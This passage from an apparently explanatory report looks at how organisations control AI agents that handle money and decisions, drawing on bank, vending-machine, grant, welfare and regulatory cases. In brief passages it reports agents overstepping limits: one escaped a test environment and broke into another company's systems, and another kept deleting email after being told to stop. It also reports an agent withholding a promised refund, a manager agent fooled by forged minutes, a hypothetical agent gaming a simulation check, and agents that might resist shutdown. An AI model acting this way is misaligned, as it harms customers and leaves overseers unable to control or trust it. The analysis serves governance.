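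Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye". A maker entered the details, a checker verified them and an approver made the final review. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, a contractor based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The trial court found that they needed to change three settings to keep the principal in the bank but changed only one, which all three believed was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount, and they expected the interest to leave.

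If three reviewers each miss one error in 20 and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error only once in 8,000 times. But at Citibank all three relied on the same false belief about the software, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but the rest, who had received more than $500 million, refused, according to the law firm Choate (2022). They had a strong incentive to do so, because Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. The trial court let them keep the money in February 2021. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. Citibank settled with the ten remaining lenders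 that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020). The recoverable share of the payment is a number in the exposure formula, but for more than two years it depended on how judges read New York law.

The case shows that adding approvers does not guarantee that a payment is safe. An AI approver with the same instructions might also have changed only that one setting. Revlon had just sent Citibank about $7.8 million for the interest. A much simpler program that refused to send out more than had come in for that transaction would have blocked the payment, which was more than a hundred times too large, and someone would have had to ask why it was blocked.

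### Project Vend

Most of the public evidence on how agents manage money comes from small experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was at first a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius decided what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves.

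In the first phase, in early 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic describes several errors. For a time the agent told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up their cost and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were eligible for its 25% staff discount, it announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

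Ordinary controls would stop the most expensive of these errors. A checkout that takes its payment details from a fixed record cannot direct customers to an invented account, and one with a record of what each item cost can block sales below that amount. No such control would have made the agent accept $100 for the drinks, but a business can easily absorb a missed profit.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic let the agent see what it had paid for its stock and instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. The improvement is therefore evidence for letting an agent buy and sell while a person controls the release of money, but it gives little evidence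 about an agent that pays by itself.

Anthropic also appointed an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to approve the shop's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the item's full price on each. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for leniency towards customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its manager.

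The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both supported a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Such shared blind spots are a problem for the six agencies' recommendation that several agents approve actions of moderate stakes. If the agents share a model and see the same information, their agreement may be little more reliable than that of Citibank's three reviewers.

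Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to cheat it. The newspaper reported that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after giving away most of its stock, including a games console. One reporter used forged board minutes to get past the AI manager. As with the forged invoice email, nobody had checked the minutes against an independent record.

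A stricter agent can refund too little. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6 running a simulated vending business, with instructions to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then withheld it to save money. A firm that checks only whether its agent refunds too much would miss this, so reconciliation should also compare refunds promised with refunds paid.

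These tests show that people will try to talk an agent out of money and sometimes succeed. The sums were small and many of Anthropic's customers were trying to trick the agent for fun, so a firm can't use the results to estimate how often a newer model would make a bad payment. Andon Labs has continued the project anyway, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

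### Signed mandates and disputed charges

When an agent shops on someone's behalf, the seller and the bank need to know what that person authorised. Several payment schemes launched in 2025 try to record this. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses *mandates*, which are statements of what the user has authorised. Each mandate carries a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the text.

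A user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact final basket she sees, such as running shoes at $110. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance, such as one for shoes in her size at up to $120 by Friday. The bank or card network then receives a payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

An intent mandate is in effect a signed delegated limit, and it can have the same gap. If a company authorises "office supplies up to $100 an order" but sets no total, its agent can drain the account in the same way as the faulty refund loop.

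OpenAI and the payments company Stripe took a different approach in their Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025. The agent gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller and only up to a set amount. The seller still handles the order, refunds and any complaints, as in an ordinary online sale.

A mandate helps establish who is right in a dispute. If the agent pays $140 for the shoes, the user can show that she allowed only $120. If it pays $115 for a colour she dislikes, the seller can show that she never specified one. But who bears the loss still depends on card-network rules, contracts and consumer law. A cardholder disputes the charge with her bank, which can reverse the payment and recover the money from the seller. Sellers generally bear the cost of fraudulent online charges unless the cardholder's bank authenticated the purchase. The company that supplied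 the agent usually has no part in this process, so anyone who blames the agent has to pursue that company separately.

US federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. A debit transfer, however, generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The debit rule predates AI agents, and it is not clear how it applies to a consumer who has given one her password.

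Companies have less protection than consumers. In the US, a bank that followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can usually hold a business customer to a transfer, even if the customer never authorised it. A firm should therefore assume it will bear the cost of whatever its purchasing agent buys with valid credentials, and set the spending limit in the mandate accordingly.

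### The cancelled humanities grants

An organisation can also do harm by withholding money. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and culture. The grants were worth over $100 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

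The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had an established process for reviewing grants, but officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body then led by Elon Musk, departed from it. SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, reports that they had Biden-era grants reviewed for connections to subjects such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). They used AI tools to find these connections. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a law firm's summary, reports that the process relied on terms such as "history", "culture" and "identity". A search for "history" could match almost any grant at an agency that funds the humanities. PBS reports that ChatGPT's output labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI.

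Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful on 7 May 2026, in a case brought by the American Council of Learned Societies and other groups. She found that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government had argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not its own. She rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

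The judge also found that DOGE, rather than anyone at the NEH, had carried out the cancellations and that it had no legal authority to do so, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. In terms of payment controls, the people who gave the final approval had a delegated limit of zero, meaning they had no authority to approve any cancellation. A more accurate classifier would not have made the cancellations lawful, because the court objected both to sorting grants by viewpoint and to the people who did it.

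The judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations and ordered it to withdraw the termination letters, but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. By then thirteen months had passed. A researcher who had let an assistant go or missed a season in the archives could not get that time back, even if the money eventually came.

None of this harm would have appeared in the government's accounts, because the government kept the money. An organisation that allocates money can let an agent check that applications are complete and budgets add up. But it should reserve the decision to cancel an award for a person who has the authority to make it and the time to read the file. One person spending twenty minutes on each of the 1,400 files would have finished in about twelve weeks.

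## Decisions about individuals that the law keeps for people

The exposure test is the wrong test for decisions to refuse a loan, stop a benefit or dismiss a worker, because the person affected bears most of the harm when the decision is wrong. That person did not choose the risk and gets little or none of the money that automation saves.

An organisation may even profit from its errors. Suppose a lender makes $300 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. On average, it loses money by lending to anyone with more than a 5.7% chance of defaulting. If it rejects 1,000 applicants who each have an 8% chance, it turns away about 920 people who would have repaid. Rejecting them may be sound business, but the lender has little financial reason to find out which applicants it misjudged.

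Legislators have therefore written rules that apply regardless of how much loss the organisation can absorb. Most allow some automation but specify when a person must take part, what that person must be able to do, and what the individual affected can demand afterwards.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court treated this right as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody complains.

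The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the individual, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the individual explicitly consents. The individual can still ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Under Article 83, the maximum fine for breaking these rules is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

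An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having a machine recommend and a person nominally decide. The court's ruling in the SCHUFA case makes this harder. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

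The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that the score itself is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank generally would not have had one to give.

The same reasoning probably applies to a firm that scores people with its own agent. If its clerks reject 990 of the 1,000 applicants whom the agent marks as poor risks, marking an applicant looks very much like deciding to reject them. However, the court did not say what percentage would be enough, and its ruling concerned scoring by an outside agency.

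In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. The contract exception would apply even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describe the proposal as a move away from a general prohibition. Member states seemed less keen on the change, and EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

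The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament start once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a new text.

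### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed this part of it. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox sums up the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that in all other cases people would lose the right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

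These safeguards apply only if a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets a demanding test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change it. The review has to come before the decision takes effect.

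The reviewer has to do this for every decision. Checking a sample may be enough for dispatch emails, but the ICO rejects it here because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Helping to design the system doesn't count as human involvement either.

Many employers would fail this test. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that most employers it examined thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, when in practice it was making some of them. In its case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review them all, but reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

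Suppose 600 people apply and the software marks 350 of them red. Spending four minutes on each of those applications would take about 23 hours. An employer that doesn't want to spend that time may let the software reject them if it applies the safeguards, but it may not skip the safeguards by counting a glance as a review. Telling applicants that software rejected them matters as much as offering a review, because people who don't know are unlikely to ask for one.

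The guidance was a draft in mid-2026 and may still change. It will inform a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon expected later that year.

### Overseers and double checks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems more than individual decisions. It classes a system as high-risk if an organisation uses it for purposes such as hiring and firing, judging creditworthiness or deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

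Article 14 requires the system's developer to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Either company can be fined for breaking these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

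Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision. An employer could satisfy Article 26 with a trained overseer who watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong, and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting the system reject applicants on its own. The employer has to check its process against both laws.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd that match a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule is this cautious because wrong matches can outnumber correct ones when few of the people scanned are on the list. If cameras scan 50,000 people, five of whom are on the list, a system that finds all five but wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others produces about 55 matches, of which about 50 are wrong.

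The word "separately" matters because two officers who study the same blurred photograph could easily make the same mistake, as Citibank's approvers did. At least one should look for other evidence of who the person is. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule if under that law the rule is disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

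The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates follow the agreement reported in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

### California's bill on firing by software

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, covers a narrower group of decisions. It would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss a worker. On 3 September, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) reported that the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. If he signed it, employers must comply from 1 July 2027. Employers should check whether he did, because he vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

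A person would have to "review and corroborate" a decision if the software was the main evaluator, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Workers would have the right to know that AI had contributed to the decision and could ask to see the data.

"Corroborate" seems to require more than rereading the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a picker who scanned 40% fewer parcels than her colleagues in March. A manager who opens the dashboard will see the same 40%, but the repair log may show that the picker's scanner was broken for two weeks.

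Newsom had objected in 2025 that the earlier bill, which also covered hiring and promotion, imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools, HR Dive reported. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the 2026 bill dropped advance notice and required employers to notify workers only after using the system. This is cheaper for employers, but a worker would learn about the software only after it had contributed to her dismissal.

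### Robodebt

Some of the most damaging automated decisions of recent years were made without AI. Between July 2015 and November 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients based on simple division.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one.

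For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job. For each of the remaining 13 fortnights, she claims a benefit of A$500 and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), she appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The scheme therefore bills her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

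To clear the debt, she had to prove what she had earned, perhaps with payslips from several years before. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The markers on vulnerable people's files that should have protected them often lapsed. The government passed some of the debts to private collectors.

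Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

The scheme continued despite repeated warnings. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The government did not stop raising debts solely by this method until November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

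A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out this advice. According to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*, Holmes accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality.

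Holmes also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had failed to make an obvious inquiry and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. The Goulburn Post reports that she rejected as "untrue" his testimony that officials had told him averaging was established practice. Morrison disputed the findings against him. Holmes recommended that several unnamed people face criminal or civil proceedings. In September 2024 the public service commissioner reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

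The software did the division correctly, and a human clerk told to apply the same rule would have produced the same false debts more slowly. Responsibility therefore lay with the people who chose the rule and those who kept it after learning it was unlawful.

In 2020 the government agreed to a class-action settlement worth A$1.2 billion and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Most of the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. SBS reported that Holmes advised against a separate compensation scheme because she thought it would be too complex, and recommended higher benefit payments instead. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

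A national government can afford sums like these, but some of the people it pursued could not cope with a debt letter. The mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Commission.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight often make matters worse. He surveyed 40 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot oversee an algorithm's decisions, though the policies depend on their doing so.

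His second criticism is that the requirement makes a flawed system look legitimate. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can promise that a person will check it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

The ICO's findings support the first criticism, at least where one manager faces hundreds of applications. Green said in an interview quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". UK law also gives employers a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, as Green fears. If a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, the decision falls outside the automated-decision rules, and the applicant loses the rights those rules provide.

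Green would make institutions responsible for the main check. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency would need approval before adopting the algorithm. If Australia had done this, the department would have had to show that averaged income matched what people earned each fortnight, and checking a few hundred old cases would have shown that it often didn't.

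But institutions fail too. Cabinet's decision on Robodebt was based on a misleading summary, and the Royal Commission criticised both the Information Commissioner's and the Ombudsman's offices, which were supposed to protect the public. Green could fairly answer that neither process was the open review he proposes, but a public vote based on a similarly misleading summary would not have been much better.

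The best reply to Green is that people oversee decisions in more than one way. A clerk may be poor at spotting 30 errors among 3,000 files but able to correct one when a claimant shows her a payslip. No review held before a system starts can foresee every missing payslip or broken scanner, so someone has to be able to hear the individual and change the result. Green's proposal allows this if the agency can show that the person makes a difference.

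An organisation should therefore expect its reviewers to correct individual cases and should not use their presence to justify a rule that is wrong for thousands of people. A private company has no electorate to approve its systems, but its board can at least demand the evidence Green wants before the first decision, and ask afterwards how often reviewers changed the outcome.

### Which steps an agent can take

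An organisation can often automate decisions that favour the individual. An insurer might let an agent pay any claim under $2,000 that matches the policy and send all others to a person. If the agent pays too much, the insurer bears the loss, which it can limit by capping the agent's running total of payments.

This works only if accepting one person doesn't mean rejecting another. If 600 people apply for ten interview places, an agent that chooses ten has also rejected 590. Even without such competition, the insurer should compare who is paid immediately with who has to wait, because an agent that sends one ethnic group's claims for review more often could discriminate through delay alone.

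Applying fixed rules is another candidate for automation. The ICO does not count software as making a separate automated decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. But Robodebt also applied a fixed rule, so the organisation has to be sure that the rule tests the right fact. Whether a driver holds a licence is such a fact, provided the record is correct.

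The division below is stricter than UK law, which would allow software to make many of these refusals with safeguards.

| Decision | What an agent may do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | Pay small claims that match the policy, under a running total | Any refusal or reduction |
| Loan | Approve within fixed limits | Any refusal based on a judgement of the applicant |
| Job application | Check for a legally required licence and arrange interviews | Who goes forward and who does not |
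| Welfare benefit | Flag differences between records | Whether a debt exists, and any cut or recovery |
| Discipline or dismissal | Collect the relevant records | Whether the records are right, and what follows |
| Remote face match | Propose a match | Whether it is correct, with two people checking separately |

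## Naming the person who answers for an automated action

An organisation should name the person who answers for an automated process before anything goes wrong, because people are unlikely to agree afterwards. Entrepreneur reports that researchers at the Wharton School asked business leaders who should answer for a consequential error by an AI agent. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, and similar shares chose that employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

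*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, traces these figures to *The Adaptive Advantage*, which Wharton released on 13 October as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). The study surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at US companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders the question, they most often said they had never thought about it. The even split may therefore reflect guesses more than settled views.

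Many executives are also unsure who is in charge of AI at their own companies. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey by Pearl Meyer, a pay and leadership consultancy, in which only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. In an earlier Pearl Meyer survey of 108 people, covered by Fortune (2026), 90% of board members placed responsibility for leading AI with the most senior executives and their direct reports, while the executives themselves were split four ways.

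Some IT executives expect to answer for AI agents that their departments never approved. UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) describes a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives in the US. Three in four thought IT leaders would take the blame if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Six in ten agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisations. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from these worries. But if the figures are even roughly right, many companies are likely to blame the wrong person when an agent fails.

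### Control and knowledge

Aristotle held that people deserve blame only for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Most later accounts of responsibility keep some version of both conditions. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they could have affected it and knew, or could have found out, what was likely to happen.

In the forged-invoice case, the finance manager had control over the payment, since she could have refused it, but she didn't know that the bank details were new because her screen didn't show it. It would be unfair to blame her unless she had some other reason to doubt the details.

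The operator of a machine ordinarily answers for what it does because she decides how to use it and can predict the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this isn't true of machines that learn in use. Such a machine changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility. Most of today's agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but his argument still partly applies because their behaviour depends on whatever they happen to read.

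A common reply is that people who deploy an unpredictable system knowingly accept the risk. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin applied this idea to self-driving cars in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They argued that everyone who uses such a car exposes other people to a risk, so users as a group could fairly bear the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens instead proposed, in a 2015 paper on automated warfare, that a person of high standing could agree in advance to answer for a machine's actions, even those she could not have foreseen.

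The reply is a better reason to make someone pay and explain than to blame them. Suppose a firm tests its agent thoroughly and limits the possible loss, and the agent still fails in a way no expert had imagined. The firm should pay, since it chose to take the risk and kept the savings. But it is hard to say that anyone there did wrong, so Matthias is partly right. Having someone agree in advance to take the blame doesn't remove this difficulty, because a person blamed for something she can't influence is a scapegoat even if she agreed to it.

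But few business failures are that surprising. Nobody at the manufacturer could have predicted the particular forged email, but fraudsters have sent companies false bank details for decades, so anyone designing a payment process should have expected an attempt. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that responsibility gaps depend on the arrangements people make, not on the technology alone. This seems right for ordinary payments, messages and code changes, where an organisation can prevent most of the gap by deciding beforehand who must know what and who can intervene.

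### When blame falls on the nearest person

If nobody makes those arrangements, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator with little control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

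One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut and made decisions that worsened the loss of coolant. They received much of the public blame. The finance manager's screen was misleading in much the same way.

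A harder case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board gave her distraction as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

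Vasquez was partly to blame, because an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. But people watching a machine that rarely fails become inattentive, and Uber could have planned for that. After a failure, an organisation can ask whether a careful person with the same screen, time and powers would have prevented it. If not, the organisation should examine the role of whoever set those conditions.

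In the Wharton study, 48% of managers let AI do work only if a person approves it first, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh. Unless those approvers have a real chance of finding errors, they will mainly be there to take the blame for them.

### Why responsibility has to come before the failure

A company needs a named owner for an automated action even though the law will hold the company itself responsible. DeBardeleben (2026) explains why in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. People consider the risk to their careers before they make a decision, whereas the consequences of an agent's decision fall on other people after it has acted. DeBardeleben calls this difference *accountability asymmetry*.

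His example is an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by loosening the accuracy requirement or by removing the measurement that revealed the fault. Either change would meet the agent's goal but ruin the science. A scientist tempted to do the same would have to consider what would happen if colleagues found out.

Liability gives the company a reason to be careful but does not restrain the agent directly. Unless someone turns that reason into limits and checks before the agent acts, liability "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact". Developers might remove this asymmetry by building agents that cared about their own survival or reputation, but DeBardeleben warns that such agents might resist shutdown or conceal their mistakes. For most employers, that risk would outweigh the benefit.

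He also objects to saying that an agent "went rogue", because the phrase hides the human decisions involved. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the agent to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such work and relied on containment that failed. Someone at OpenAI could explain each of those decisions, though probably no one person could explain them all.

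### An assignment procedure

The organisation should start by giving each automated process one accountable owner. Two people can share the work, but if both are accountable, each may assume the other is monitoring the process. The owner should normally be the head of the activity, such as the head of accounts payable for supplier payments, because that person decides how it runs. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, told ITPro that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

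The risk team is a poor choice of owner, because it should be checking the process and can't do that independently while also running it. A vendor cannot own the process, since it doesn't decide what the organisation lets the agent do. The employee using the agent is suitable only if she can change its permissions and limits, which few employees can do.

The owner must be able to stop the process without asking permission. For the retailer whose payment loop may release ten $50,000 payments an hour, waiting two hours for a director's consent could cost $1 million. The owner must also be able to stop an agent that isn't following instructions. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She messaged it several times from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she terminated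 the program manually. An owner therefore needs a switch that cuts off the agent's credentials, and should practise using it.

Next, the organisation decides who will explain each kind of decision behind the process, because the owner answers for the whole process but will not have made every choice in it.

| Matter | Who answers | What that person should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Whoever approved the workflow and its checks | How the process would catch errors that people could foresee |
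| Granted authority | Whoever gave the agent each permission | Why the agent needed it and what limited its use |
| Individual approval | The person who approved the action | What she saw, what she checked and what she could have refused |
| Supplier defect | The supplier, pursued by whoever manages the contract | Whether the product did what the supplier promised |

One person may appear in several rows of the table, especially in a small firm. Each popular answer in the Wharton survey fits part of it. The employee may have approved the action, her manager may have granted the authority, the risk team may have set standards for the design, and the vendor may have supplied a faulty product. The respondents disagreed partly because the question led them to choose only one.

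An organisation should review the last row before it signs a contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An organisation that accepts such terms should assume it will bear the cost of a defect, whatever the courts eventually decide about them.

The assignments then go into a short written record. For the manufacturer it could read as follows.

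| Entry | Supplier payments |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; deputy: financial controller |
| Goal given to the agent | Match invoices to orders and prepare payments |
| Authority | Read invoices and prepare payments up to £50,000; no access to bank details |
| Granted by | Finance director, 3 March |
| Approver | Finance manager, no more than 40 payments a day |
| Supplier contact | Purchasing manager |
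| How to stop it | Disable the agent's payment credentials; last tested 1 September |
| Expiry | 3 March next year, or when the owner leaves |

The dates let the organisation identify who held each role on the day of a failure, even if someone else holds it now. The expiry rule prevents a process from running for years under the name of someone who has left. An organisation can make the record mandatory by refusing to issue credentials without one, which would also expose many of the unapproved agents that worried the IT executives.

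A record like this takes perhaps an hour to write. That is too long to spend on every small experiment, but a legal department could put all its document-summarising agents under one entry. Overseeing the processes takes more of the owner's time than writing the records. Half an hour a week on each of 40 processes would take up half her working week. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the management term *span of control* for the number of agents a person can reliably oversee. They note that it depends on the task, so no single number will suit every owner.

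A named owner could become another scapegoat if the organisation treated answering for a failure as the same as deserving blame for it. The owner always has to explain what happened, put it right and accept the consequences of her own decisions. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known and done. The record gives her some protection. If she asked for a limit and the finance director refused it, the record should include the refusal.

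### When one agent instructs another

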